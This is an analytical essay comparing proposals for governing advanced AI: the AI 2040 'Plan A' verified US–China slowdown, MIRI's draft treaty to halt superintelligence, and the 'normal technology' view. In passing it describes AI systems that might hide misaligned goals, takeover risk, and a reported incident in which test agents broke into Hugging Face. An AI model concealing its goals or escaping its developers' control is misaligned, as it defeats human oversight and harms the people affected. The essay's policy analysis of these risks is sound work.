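# Ideal and Achievable Policy on the Risks of Advanced AI

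## What should be done and what can be enacted

Policy on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) covers what governments, companies and international bodies should do about systems that may come to match or exceed human abilities. Writers on the subject approach it in two ways that are easily confused. *Ideal governance* is the set of arrangements people would choose if they could cooperate well enough to build them. *Actor-focused policy* is based on what a particular government, company or group is able and willing to do. A writer on ideal governance may propose a treaty that no government is ready to sign, while an actor-focused adviser may help pass a law next year that leaves most of the danger in place.

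Much of the argument concerns *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. It also concerns *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that six authors published in July 2026, recommends a path that they think unlikely. Under its central proposal, Plan A, the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The AI Futures Project, a US research nonprofit, introduced Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one "plausible enough to aim for". The six authors give Plan A "or something like it" a 5–20% chance, according to the summary of *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo. *What Is AI 2040?*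 (Hamamoto, 2026) cites a lower range, 3–15%, from a supplement to the plan; the looser wording of the podcast's summary may account for the difference. Hamamoto also reports that the six authors think the most likely path is a race at close to full speed, to which they give 25–50%.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have worked out in great detail a plan that they expect governments not to follow. When 80,000 Hours asked which part was least likely to happen, Kokotajlo said he thought a major deal with China was unlikely, as was any rule that made companies go much slower than they could. He thought a requirement to publish nearly all AI research was probably the least likely. "But I still think it's good," he added, "so that's what we're advocating for."

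Someone can consistently recommend a policy they don't expect to happen, just as a doctor can advise a patient to stop smoking while privately expecting the patient to carry on. But the doctor then has to decide what else to prescribe, and whether the advice about smoking has left the patient unwilling to listen to any other advice. A figure like 5–20% is a forecast of what will happen, so it combines the chance that the two governments make a serious attempt with the chance that a serious attempt would work. A plan can therefore have poor odds simply because nobody has yet persuaded anyone to try it. Only the chance that a serious attempt would work bears on feasibility in the sense that later sections need.

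### The place of the ideal in AI governance research

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides the field into three clusters. The *technical landscape* covers the inputs, possibilities and constraints of AI, including how fast it may progress, how to measure and forecast that progress, and how hard it is to make the systems safe. *AI politics* covers how firms, governments, publics and researchers deal with one another, with topics ranging from inequality and surveillance to races between countries and how to avoid or end them. *AI ideal governance* covers the "structures and dynamics we would ideally create" for the transition to advanced AI.

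Someone studying the politics of a private AI laboratory would look at the regulations that now bind it and at what its investors reward, while someone studying ideal governance would ask what a laboratory committed to safety would write into its constitution and which values would guide it. Both need to understand what is technically possible, because ideal governance assumes more cooperation but not better technology. If no inspector could tell what a data centre was computing, for example, a treaty that depended on such inspections would fail even among governments eager to comply.

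In 2018 there was little to put in the last cluster. Dafoe gave it about four pages, with headings for values and principles, institutions and mechanisms, and positive visions. AI politics got about fourteen pages and the technical landscape about nineteen.

The imbalance is odd, given how much weight Dafoe placed on institutions elsewhere in the agenda. He considered the right institutions "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the extreme risks. Without them, he thought, getting through safely might take a technical miracle. If he was right, it is very important to know which institutions are the right ones, and four pages of questions are only a small start. Readers who think the main obstacle is the technical problem of controlling AI will be less troubled, since on that view even excellent institutions would still need a solution that nobody has.

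### Reasoning backward and reasoning forward

Dafoe's clusters sort research by subject. *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) instead describes ten ways of thinking about which interventions would make AI go better. The difference between ideal governance and actor-focused policy reappears there as a difference in the direction of reasoning.

One can start from a good outcome and work back, which Stein-Perlman calls considering "theories of victory". This means imagining a future in which things went well, identifying the conditions necessary and sufficient for it, and asking how to bring them about. If the good future is one in which nobody builds superintelligence before researchers know how to make it safe, then every country able to build it must hold back. Those countries therefore need an agreement and, since they distrust each other, a way to check compliance. A few more steps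 like this lead to particular people in particular ministries, though the method does not guarantee that they will be interested.

Another approach is to start with what a particular actor can do. Stein-Perlman observes that this can be more useful than reasoning back from what would be good when the actor has distinctive abilities and is likely to try good ideas that others bring to it. He uses the term *affordance* for a possible action that someone could describe to an actor such that the actor would then do something like it. The reason to look for affordances is that there are probably excellent actions that a government or company would be happy to take but would not think of unaided. Finding them requires knowing how the actor thinks, what its incentives are, and where its blind spots lie.

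This is much narrower than a list of powers, though Stein-Perlman does draw up such lists. States can regulate, nationalise companies, fund research, make treaties, and disrupt or attack projects abroad. AI laboratories can share safety research, open themselves to an outside auditor, merge, or commit to stopping their own work and assisting another project. A government has the legal power to nationalise a company, but nationalisation is an affordance only if its officials would take up the suggestion. Stein-Perlman also concedes that the most innovative affordances will not be things that an actor already does, so a catalogue of past behaviour is of limited help.

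Backward reasoning can end in an action that nobody will perform. Forward reasoning avoids this problem, but it does not ensure that the actions it finds add up to safety. For instance, 80,000 Hours lists some incremental measures that policy specialists could pursue now, including chip tracking, whistleblower protection and more AI expertise inside government. An official might well agree to all of them, but judging whether they would bring a country any closer to a verified international slowdown requires some picture of that slowdown. Stein-Perlman presents the search for affordances as a complement to backward reasoning, and that seems right.

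Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy, gave the name "nearcasting" to a compromise between asking what should be done and asking what can be enacted. The strategist assumes that the decisive events happen in a world much like today's, then asks what goals would make sense there and what existing actors could do to bring about a good outcome. This is less useful to anyone who expects AI to have radically changed politics by the time the decisions are made.

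### Three objections to ideal governance

Arrangements that presuppose a level of cooperation the world lacks may seem a waste of time to officials who want to know what to do now. Sceptics have argued that working out such arrangements is dangerous, saps motivation, and gives no guidance.

The charge that utopian thinking is dangerous comes from liberal criticism of utopias during the Cold War. It has two parts, one of which concerns pluralism. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick listed several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Henry Ford and the Buddha, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for each of them. Someone who designs ideal institutions for all of humanity risks assuming that it could. The reply is that a design for institutions need not prescribe how anyone lives, and that some utopias consist of little besides freedom. Karnofsky polled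 people on which of several imagined utopias they would most like to live in, and the one built around individual freedom did much better than the less liberal ones.

The other part concerns ends and means. Karl Popper held that utopianism leads to violence, and a sufficiently attractive picture of the future might well persuade people to drop ordinary safeguards to reach it. Defenders of ideal governance answer that an ideal can be provisional, and that people can revise it when they think of something better. This is a good answer for most institutions, but it is weaker for advanced AI, where pursuing the ideal may involve steps that nobody can reverse. In the closing years of Plan A, as Hamamoto describes them, people hand over so much to AI systems that they could no longer shut everything down if they wanted to, so they would have to make any revisions before then.

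Sceptics worry that describing an ideal without a way to reach it leads people to lament how far away it is rather than act. Fear may also motivate people better than hope, since nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad and far fewer agree on what would be good. The usual replies are that different things move different people, and that it is unfair to demand a full political programme from everyone who describes a goal. The reception of *AI 2040* gives some support to both sides. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" about world leadership, but also raises the possibility that its optimism about prosperity could win more support than the fear on which the AI safety movement has so far relied.

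A related complaint is that ideal policies look weird, which may be unavoidable. An educated courtier of a medieval king would find a secular democracy strange, with women in office and an economy that runs on lending at interest. He would ask how order survives without a divinely appointed ruler, and he would expect floods and plagues as divine punishment. If advanced AI changes society as much as the last thousand years did, any honest and reasonably detailed account of how to govern the result will seem similarly strange to present readers, and an account that sounds sensible has probably left something out.

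*AI 2040* moved its material on dividing up the galaxies out of the main text to avoid putting off policymakers in Washington, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing. The ending alarmed readers anyway. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that part of him wished the ending had been left out, and part of him thought that readers were right to be alarmed and needed to face it. Candour of this sort hurts a field that already struggles to look respectable, and some of the harm falls on colleagues who are trying to get a modest bill through a committee.

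The remaining objection is that ideals do not guide action. The basic reply is that people choosing between policies already rely on some view of where they want to go. Anyone who wants AI to take over only dull work, so that people keep fulfilling jobs, has reason to favour AI that works alongside them, while anyone who would be glad for it to take over all work should be thinking about a universal basic income. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about regulation in general, that one has to know what one is aiming for in order to regulate or to react. Alexander recalls that Kokotajlo meant Plan A partly as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes to ban data centres or gut safety rules, voters can ask where the proposal leads and whether that is as good as Plan A.

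A sceptic may object that the future of AI is too uncertain for any such plan to survive. One response is to choose aims that can be reached by several different routes. Another is to value the planning more than the plan. Kokotajlo, for example, expects any success to come from muddling through, but thinks preparation improves the odds.

These replies show that an ideal is useful as a standard for judging policy, but not that it helps anyone decide what to do when others fall short of it. Alexander explains that Plan A stipulates that the United States makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as one would expect. The plan is therefore instructive for a president who is prepared to carry out all of it, but one prepared to carry out only a third cannot simply work out from the plan which third to choose.

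### Why the gap is wide for AI

Most public policy falls short of what its designers would like. Three features of advanced AI make the shortfall unusually large.

Much of the harm falls on people who are not responsible for it. Dafoe treats the extreme risks of AI as harms of this kind, called negative externalities, and adds that they may be enormous, hard to predict, and spread across borders and generations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frontier developer gains 10 units by skipping a safety test, and that skipping it imposes an expected harm of 100 units on the world, of which 2 fall on the developer. The developer then gains 8 units on balance, while the world as a whole loses 90. Everyone together would choose a rule that requires the test, but the developer has no reason to want one. A national government has more reason to require the test, because it counts the harm to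 all its citizens, but it has little reason to count the harm to foreigners or people not yet born.

Competition makes this worse because it weakens even a conscientious developer's reasons for restraint. Suppose the developer cares about all 100 units of harm. If a rival will skip the same test and release an equally dangerous model, most of the harm happens anyway, and the developer gives up its 10 units for very little benefit. Dafoe expected the risk from AI that does not share human values to be much greater if laboratories and countries race, since safety measures take time and resources. A binding rule on both developers would solve this problem, provided that each could see the other obeying it. Without such a rule, both may skip the test even if each sincerely prefers a world in which both run it.

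Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours one of the roughly one hundred role-playing exercises that his team has run on the subject. In that exercise, the AI systems at several companies warned that they probably could not make their successors safe, and recommended a pause. The chief executives told them to go faster, because otherwise a rival would win. The episode shows how readily people in that role reason this way, but it is not evidence of what real chief executives would do, since participants were playing the part.

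Finally, people disagree about how large the danger is and when to expect it. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that humans would lose control of AI under present race conditions. Semafor reports that those who want to accelerate AI dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. The claim they dismiss is stronger than Kokotajlo's. Even close colleagues differ on timing. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors finished their previous scenario in 2025, his median date for AI with general human-level ability was 2028, while his co-authors' medians, according to Hamamoto, ranged from 2031 to 2035.

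This kind of disagreement does more damage than it would in air pollution control, where officials can measure the smoke and count hospital admissions. The worst harms from AI have not happened, so they cannot be measured in the same way. Kokotajlo also argues that a capable system with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, in which case the evidence that would settle the dispute could arrive too late. The parties also disagree about which policy is ideal, not only about how much of it is achievable. Someone who thinks the danger is small may believe the best policy is to build as fast as possible. That person sees little gap between what should be done and what can be enacted, since *AI 2040* also considers a race the most likely outcome.

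## Three accounts of what should be done about advanced AI

Three proposals cover most of the disagreement about the ideal policy. *AI 2040* recommends a slow, jointly supervised advance towards superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, considers superintelligence built with present methods a threat to human survival, and its researchers have drafted a treaty that would stop the advance. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology, that societies should respond to it with resilience and ordinary regulation, and that drastic restrictions would do more harm than good.

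### Plan A: a supervised slowdown

Plan A rests on a forecast that, if nobody intervenes, companies will automate AI research in about 2030, each generation of AI will speed up work on the next, and superintelligence will follow almost at once. Kokotajlo expects the automation sooner. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising his 80,000 Hours interview, give his median as the end of 2028. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the dangers that worry him and his colleagues, including loss of control over AI, governments with too little time to respond, extreme concentration of power, and mass unemployment. A faster transition makes all of these worse, so Plan A would spread it over a decade or so. It would still be fast by ordinary standards. Hamamoto reports that the scenario's economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone.

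The president proposes the deal in 2029 and China accepts. According to Astral Codex Ten, China accepts because its leaders share the American fears about disruption and loss of control, and because China is behind and would be better off with an enforced tie than a race. Neither government trusts the other, so the terms have to work even if each expects the other to cheat whenever it can.

Controlling new chips is the easy part, because only a few companies design advanced AI chips, only a few factories make them, and a single Dutch company builds the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. The two governments would order the chip companies to sell only to licensed customers, and would post inspectors to make sure they did.

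Finding existing chips takes more work. Most are in data centres that are too large and use too much electricity to hide, and most of the rest can be traced through sales records. Hamamoto describes a process in which companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) or their equivalent declare their holdings first, smaller owners follow within a year, and anyone with undeclared chips can come forward for cash and an amnesty. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project estimates these methods would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Hamamoto points out that in the scenario's main text, each government is instead confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

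Either figure leaves a lot of chips. Hamamoto equates 0.001% of the world's AI computing power with about 2,800 H100s, so 1.5% would be roughly 4 million, though no single government would hold them all. Plan A can tolerate this because a hidden project would have only a tiny fraction as many chips as the open projects.

The two governments then move the chips they have found into licensed data centres that the other side may inspect. For the first year the rules are crude. All new training stops, companies keep running their existing models, and inspectors install devices that confirm no training is taking place. By Astral Codex Ten's estimate, the finer monitoring that the deal needs later will take a year or two to develop. This may be optimistic. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, many essential verification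 systems do not exist and core work on them has not started or is behind.

Training then resumes under a ceiling on how capable new models may be. The two countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. Private companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba do the training, and people everywhere get access to the resulting models. In the mid-2030s, once AI matches the best human experts in every field, the ceiling stops rising. Safety at this stage depends mainly on keeping the systems inside secure, closely monitored data centres while researchers, with the systems' help, learn how to make AI trustworthy. If they have not learned how by 2040, the pause can continue indefinitely.

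Kokotajlo reduces all this to four principles. The first is to buy time. The second is total research transparency, with companies publishing nearly everything about how they train models but keeping customers' conversations private. He told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The third is to spread AI broadly, so that no small group of companies or governments has far better systems than everyone else. He thinks this follows from the first two, because rivals catch up when nobody is racing ahead and the methods are public.

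The remaining principle, reversibility, addresses a problem that the other principles create. The world keeps building data centres during a long slowdown, so if the deal then collapsed, Kokotajlo says, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. The parties therefore agree to put the new data centres where they would not survive the deal's collapse. China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia, and each destroys its own machines if the other is about to seize them.

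Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with flammable structures for studying the fire. Reversibility is supposed to remove the danger, but it relies on governments destroying their most valuable assets during a crisis, when they would most want to keep them. Friedman adds that holding assets hostage in this way may invite a surprise seizure, or lead to their hasty destruction after a false alarm.

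#### Why not go slower?

Astral Codex Ten argues that the two countries should resume training despite the danger, mainly because agreements break down over time. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons held for a few decades and ended in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If a pause collapsed before achieving anything, everyone would be back in the race.

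A government that had concealed 1.5% of its chips could also use them to develop a dangerous military AI, although the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade. Meanwhile, chips and methods keep improving, and once a university's equipment is enough to train a dangerous system, inspectors can't find every machine that matters. Even if the deal holds, delay prolongs the period in which people face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats without whatever help advanced AI could give. Scott Alexander thinks this last consideration allows a somewhat longer wait than the others, but still decades rather than centuries.

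#### The method and its limits

Hamamoto explains that Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote a story rather than a policy paper because they think most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. The story stipulates good choices only for the United States, so China's acceptance of the American offer needs an explanation, but the offer itself does not.

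The exercise catches mistakes. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a rebuttal from Plan A's side to a critic who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, reports that ideas which looked good on their own often turned out to be inconsistent with other parts of the scenario. The exercise tests whether the parts of the plan fit together, but it cannot test what the scenario stipulates. Friedman objects that a stress test should not assume the political transformation on which the policy depends.

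Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, and likens this risk to playing Russian roulette with everyone. His co-author Eli Lifland is more pessimistic. In figures that Hamamoto reproduces, Lifland gives a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if the United States attempts Plan A from early 2029, compared with 25% for a race at near full speed. Their estimates may not cover quite the same thing, since a government can attempt the plan and carry it out badly. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is better than the alternatives short of a halt.

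Friedman cites the designers' own estimate that the deal has a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The plan needs about that long to reach superintelligence safely, so its success depends on whether the deal lasts, which is close to an even chance, and on how much the participants learn in the meantime.

### MIRI's draft treaty: an international halt

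MIRI's Technical Governance Team thinks nobody should risk building artificial superintelligence prematurely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that nobody knows how to align such a system with human values, and that nobody will get a second try. Researchers can correct today's models because these models are too weak to take over. Methods that work on weak systems will have to work the first time on systems strong enough to take over. The paper adds that even a 10% chance of extinction would be far above the risk governments accept in nuclear safety or any comparable field.

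The halt has to cover every country. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. The two powers would lead a coalition, sit on its executive council, and get other countries to join by offering access to AI infrastructure and security benefits, or by imposing sanctions if those offers failed.

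The central rule limits the amount of computation that anyone may use to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. The draft suggests the following thresholds:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed freely |

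Frontier developers already train well above the upper threshold. They could keep offering their existing models but could not train successors on that scale. To enforce the limits, the coalition would trace existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Plan A would settle for finding nearly all the chips. Scher and colleagues warn that even a small share of the world's chips can be a large number, enough to train a dangerous model.

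The treaty would also ban some research. This is its most controversial feature, and Scher and colleagues propose it reluctantly. Their reason is that better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The upper threshold is a hundred times the lower one, so at that pace, a little over four years of unrestricted research would let a run at the lower threshold produce what now takes a run at the upper one. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of machines, and eventually ordinary consumer computers. Sudden advances are worse because they come without warning. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was alone equivalent to about two years of normal progress.

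Scher and colleagues suggest that a ban on this research could be monitored because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers, and look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that remain legal. Self-driving cars and other narrow applications would be exempt.

The coalition would lift the restrictions once building superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, but suggest that alignment research should first have a record of success over several years, and that experts should agree its methods would work on superintelligence. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the superintelligence. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration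 of power. The halt might last decades.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the treaty. Because it leaves chips in existence, a country that withdrew could restart quickly, and others would have little time to stop it. The treaty also works only while progress depends on large amounts of computation. They judged the draft technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that it would become less adequate with delay. Once someone has trained a model that can do much of the work of AI research, limiting new training is not enough, and inspectors must also control how people use existing models. The draft is now a year old, so by their reasoning a version for today might well have to be stricter.

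### Which agreement would break down sooner?

*AI 2040* includes a full halt among its alternatives as "Plan S", for "shut it all down". In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reply from the project's side grants that Plan S might be better than Plan A. In an excerpt in hardlyworking1 (*Executive summary*), Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that the choice may depend on how optimistic one is about a US–China deal and on one's view of the alignment problem.

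Plan A's defenders assume that either deal, Plan A or a halt, may fail early. If Plan A fails after three years, people will have had three years of work from increasingly capable AI on alignment, monitoring and forecasting. If a halt fails after three years, they will have gained little besides time. Plan A's defenders also suspect that a halt would fail sooner. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a long newsletter survey of the debate, thezvi reports their reasoning that a deal needs to keep moving forward and give people some kind of dividend. Citizens who are getting richer from supervised AI have a reason to support the supervision, whereas under a halt everyone would have to give something up for decades.

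Supporters of a halt reply that its rule is much simpler, whereas Plan A requires regulators to decide repeatedly what is safe enough. One participant in the discussion imagines an Indian company publishing a small training improvement, which India's lenient regulator approves. Academics sense that the model has become smarter, though the benchmarks don't show it. The American regulator, which has 200 staff and a queue of unrelated complaints, opens talks with its Indian counterpart, but several rivals copy the technique before the talks make progress. A month later there are signs that the technique makes models more deceptive, and the president is expected to threaten war over a score on a technical test. The participant concludes that this sort of regulation could not slow progress by more than a factor of two. Both Plan A and this account of how it would fail are imagined scenarios.

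The same participant proposes a halt that would be hard to undo. The United States, China and their allies would destroy the chip factories along with many of the existing chips and the equipment needed to make more. Even if the treaty then collapsed, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could negotiate again. A supporter of Plan A replies that this is plausibly as good as Plan A but raises the problem of secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give little advantage in a world full of supervised AI, but could give a decisive one in a world that has given AI up. The halt's proposer doubts that governments frightened enough to destroy their own factories would start secret projects, and thinks spies would probably catch them if they did. Someone else notes that frightened governments would still be tempted to cheat. They would agree on a lower limit,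 but however low it was, each could gain by secretly going a little above it.

No precedent settles which deal would last longer. Arms treaties have lasted from two years to several decades, and none required members to give up something so profitable. How much durability matters also depends on a technical disagreement. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed could do it in a few years. Scher and colleagues think such a scheme might work, but call it an irresponsible gamble because early systems may be unable to solve the problem or unwilling to try honestly. Even a short-lived Plan A would accomplish a great deal if Kokotajlo is right, but it would bring the danger closer if Scher and colleagues are.

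Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a halt. He also expects people to push on even when such evidence should stop them, so the chance of a switch is more a reason to prefer Plan A to a race than to prefer it to Plan S.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that Plan A and MIRI share. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay, they argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world profoundly, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. A model can improve in months, but hospitals, courts and factories take years to reorganise around it, and have good reasons to demand evidence before they trust it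 with anything important. On this view, AI is very unlikely to go suddenly from being clever software to controlling the world, because people would have to hand over the power.

If that is correct, society can cope with AI much as it has coped with other powerful technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor call for resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. Better computer security protects a hospital whether or not the attacker uses AI. Ordinary regulators can set rules for AI in medicine, finance or transport, where they can see what it does. Governments can also spend more on learning which risks are real.

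They object to restrictions on development partly because of who would benefit. If only licensed companies and governments may build or hold capable models, those few gain power over everyone else, competition weakens, and a failure at one of them affects the whole society. They consider forecasts of AI risk too weak to justify accepting these harms. Forecasters can't estimate the probability of extinction from superintelligence from past frequencies, because nothing like it has happened, and they have no well-tested theory to use instead, so the difference between an estimate of 10% and one of 0.1% reflects different intuitions.

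Krier made both points against Plan A in July 2026, in passages that *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes. He argued that the worst horrors of the past came from states more often than from commerce, and that a system for tapping networks and shutting down most of the world's AI training would greatly help a repressive government. He complained that the inspections would catch a country that broke the agreement but not one that abused its powers. His alternative is muddling through, with precautions for a narrow set of dangers such as engineered pathogens. Ramez Naam, whom thezvi quotes, grants that the plan has anti-authoritarian aims but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian".

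Plan A's defenders reply that the American government already has most of these powers. A president can commandeer a company's output under the Defense Production Act, or cut off its revenue with export controls. They say Plan A would let foreign governments and the public see what Washington can already see. This is partly fair, but a power that exists only in law differs from one with a permanent staff and daily routines, and publicity protects citizens less where they cannot vote the government out. Krier doubts that the Chinese state would let its public see any of what regulators were doing.

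A narrower worry is that controlling chips would lead to controlling everyone's computer. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds that the largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used specialised chips. Training one frontier model on ordinary devices would require linking 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could do in secret. Governments therefore have no reason to search people's homes, at least until training methods improve enough to change these figures. MIRI's research ban is meant to prevent such improvements, and it would intrude much further into civil liberties than the chip controls.

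Scher and colleagues also respond to the case for resilience. They argue that some AI-enabled weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to use and nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defences eventually succeed, attackers may have the new capability before anyone has repaired the old systems. Normal-technology advocates can accept this for particular dangers, as Krier does for biosecurity. They disagree with Scher and colleagues about whether there will be a few such exceptions or a great many at once.

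Events in 2026 are some evidence against the normal-technology view. Astral Codex Ten credits Kokotajlo's previous scenario with predicting the rapid rise of AI coding agents in early 2026, so at least some forecasts in this field are better than guesses. But that prediction was about the lead-up to the supposed explosion, not the explosion itself, and the default date moved from 2027 in the old scenario to 2030 in the new one, partly because the new date is a different author's median. Fast progress in coding is also compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they expected methods to advance faster than adoption. Naam still thinks steep diminishing returns make a runaway acceleration in software improbable.

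The Hugging Face incident bears more directly on whether people will stay in control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test of their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. A leading developer had lost control of its own systems during a test, which should worry anyone who expects commercial incentives to keep AI under control. But people noticed the attack, investigated it, and could fix what went wrong, which is how societies learn to live with dangerous technologies. Luisa Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why developers could not keep learning from such incidents. He answered that he most fears the failures a capable system would hide.

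So the incident does not settle which view is right. Trial and error works when errors become visible while they are still small, and Narayanan and Kapoor have good historical reasons to expect that they will. Kokotajlo has a reason to think AI would be an exception, but no visible accident can confirm that reason.

The two camps agree on more than this suggests. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of shared conclusions with Kokotajlo and some of his colleagues. They agreed that AI able to do everything humans can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They still disagree, mainly about whether such AI will arrive soon.

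### Would leaders come to share Plan A's view?

Other critics accept the danger for the sake of argument but question the politics. In Plan A, American leaders come to believe by about 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy is therefore China policy. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that a typical politician sees AI and China as unrelated issues, and that superintelligence still sounds absurd to most presidential candidates. Friedman sees the same assumption in the plan's view of China. The plan attributes Beijing's lack of alarm to missing information, but Chinese leaders might fully understand the risk and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect.

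Friedman's deeper objection is that shared fear does not produce a deal. Plan A attracts China by offering it access to American methods and time to catch up, which are what the United States is least likely to concede. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to China like containment. There may be no deal that both countries would sign, and better inspections would not help, because the dispute is over what each side gets. thezvi agrees that common ground will be hard to find, but expects the gains from a deal to grow as AI becomes more capable, and notes that many peace agreements looked impossible until the day they were signed.

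Crises change what governments are willing to do. thezvi's example is Covid, when measures that had seemed unthinkable in January 2020 were policy by spring. Axios reported that by July 2026 the Trump administration had come round to the idea of AI safety, so officials' views can change. But the pandemic shows only that frightened governments act drastically, not that they will choose this particular drastic act over others.

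The reader's comment raises an obvious alternative, which is for the government to take over the AI companies if voters distrust them and the president thinks their product could overturn the balance of power. The government has legal tools for this, the idea is easy to explain to voters, and rival candidates would struggle to propose anything that sounded tougher on AI. The reader also argues that a deal with China may be incompatible with private ownership, because no government that really believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands.

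*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* insists that the plan does not propose nationalisation and that nationalisation would not be the best policy. This does not answer the comment, which was about what governments would do, not what anyone recommends. But the comment also overstates its case. Hamamoto describes an appendix to *AI 2040* in which the president merges the leading American laboratories into a single project under his control, in the branch where the United States tries to sabotage China. The scenario does not include a government takeover combined with a deal, which seems at least as likely as a deal that leaves the companies alone.

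Chip tracking and mutual inspection could survive a government takeover, since inspectors can visit a government laboratory as easily as a private one. Private ownership is not clearly incompatible with a treaty either, since the Chemical Weapons Convention already sends international inspectors into privately owned chemical plants. But a takeover would harm Plan A's third principle. It would create an army of artificial geniuses that answers to one president, which Kokotajlo fears about as much as one that answers to a few chief executives. A government could therefore adopt Plan A's measures for slowing AI down and discard those for spreading power out. The stipulation that America makes only good choices obscures this possibility.

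### When the ideal itself is in dispute

The disagreement about the ideal matters now because, on several questions, the rival accounts recommend opposite policies for the present. Plan A requires companies to publish their research so that outsiders can check it and rivals can catch up. MIRI's treaty would ban much of the same research, because each published advance makes the limits on computation harder to enforce. A legislator who requires publication therefore moves towards one ideal and away from the other, and must decide which account is right before calling the law a partial success.

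Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is undecided about Plan A. In remarks that thezvi quotes, he says he would side with its critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would move closer to Plan A if he were confident that superintelligence was coming by 2030, but he does not know which is true.

Whether a strict slowdown is worth it on average depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *B* the net benefit of the slowdown if it is, and *C* the net loss if it isn't. The slowdown is worth it when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *B* is 99 times *C*, any probability above 1% is enough. Scher and colleagues reason roughly this way when they say that a 10% chance of extinction should move any government to act. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that nobody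 knows *p* to within a factor of ten, and that *C* is not small if it includes a lasting concentration of power. Even thezvi, who thinks superintelligence is probably close, does not find it obvious that the benefits justify such large sacrifices at low probabilities.

Buterin suggests that the camps agree now on what would change their minds. They could list events such as a pandemic far worse than Covid or unemployment above 25%, and promise to consider a slowdown if enough of them happen by a given date. Each side should accept, since each expects to be proved right. thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep such a promise, because the AI industry has already rushed past many supposed red lines. If Kokotajlo is right about hidden failures, the events that matter most could not serve as triggers.

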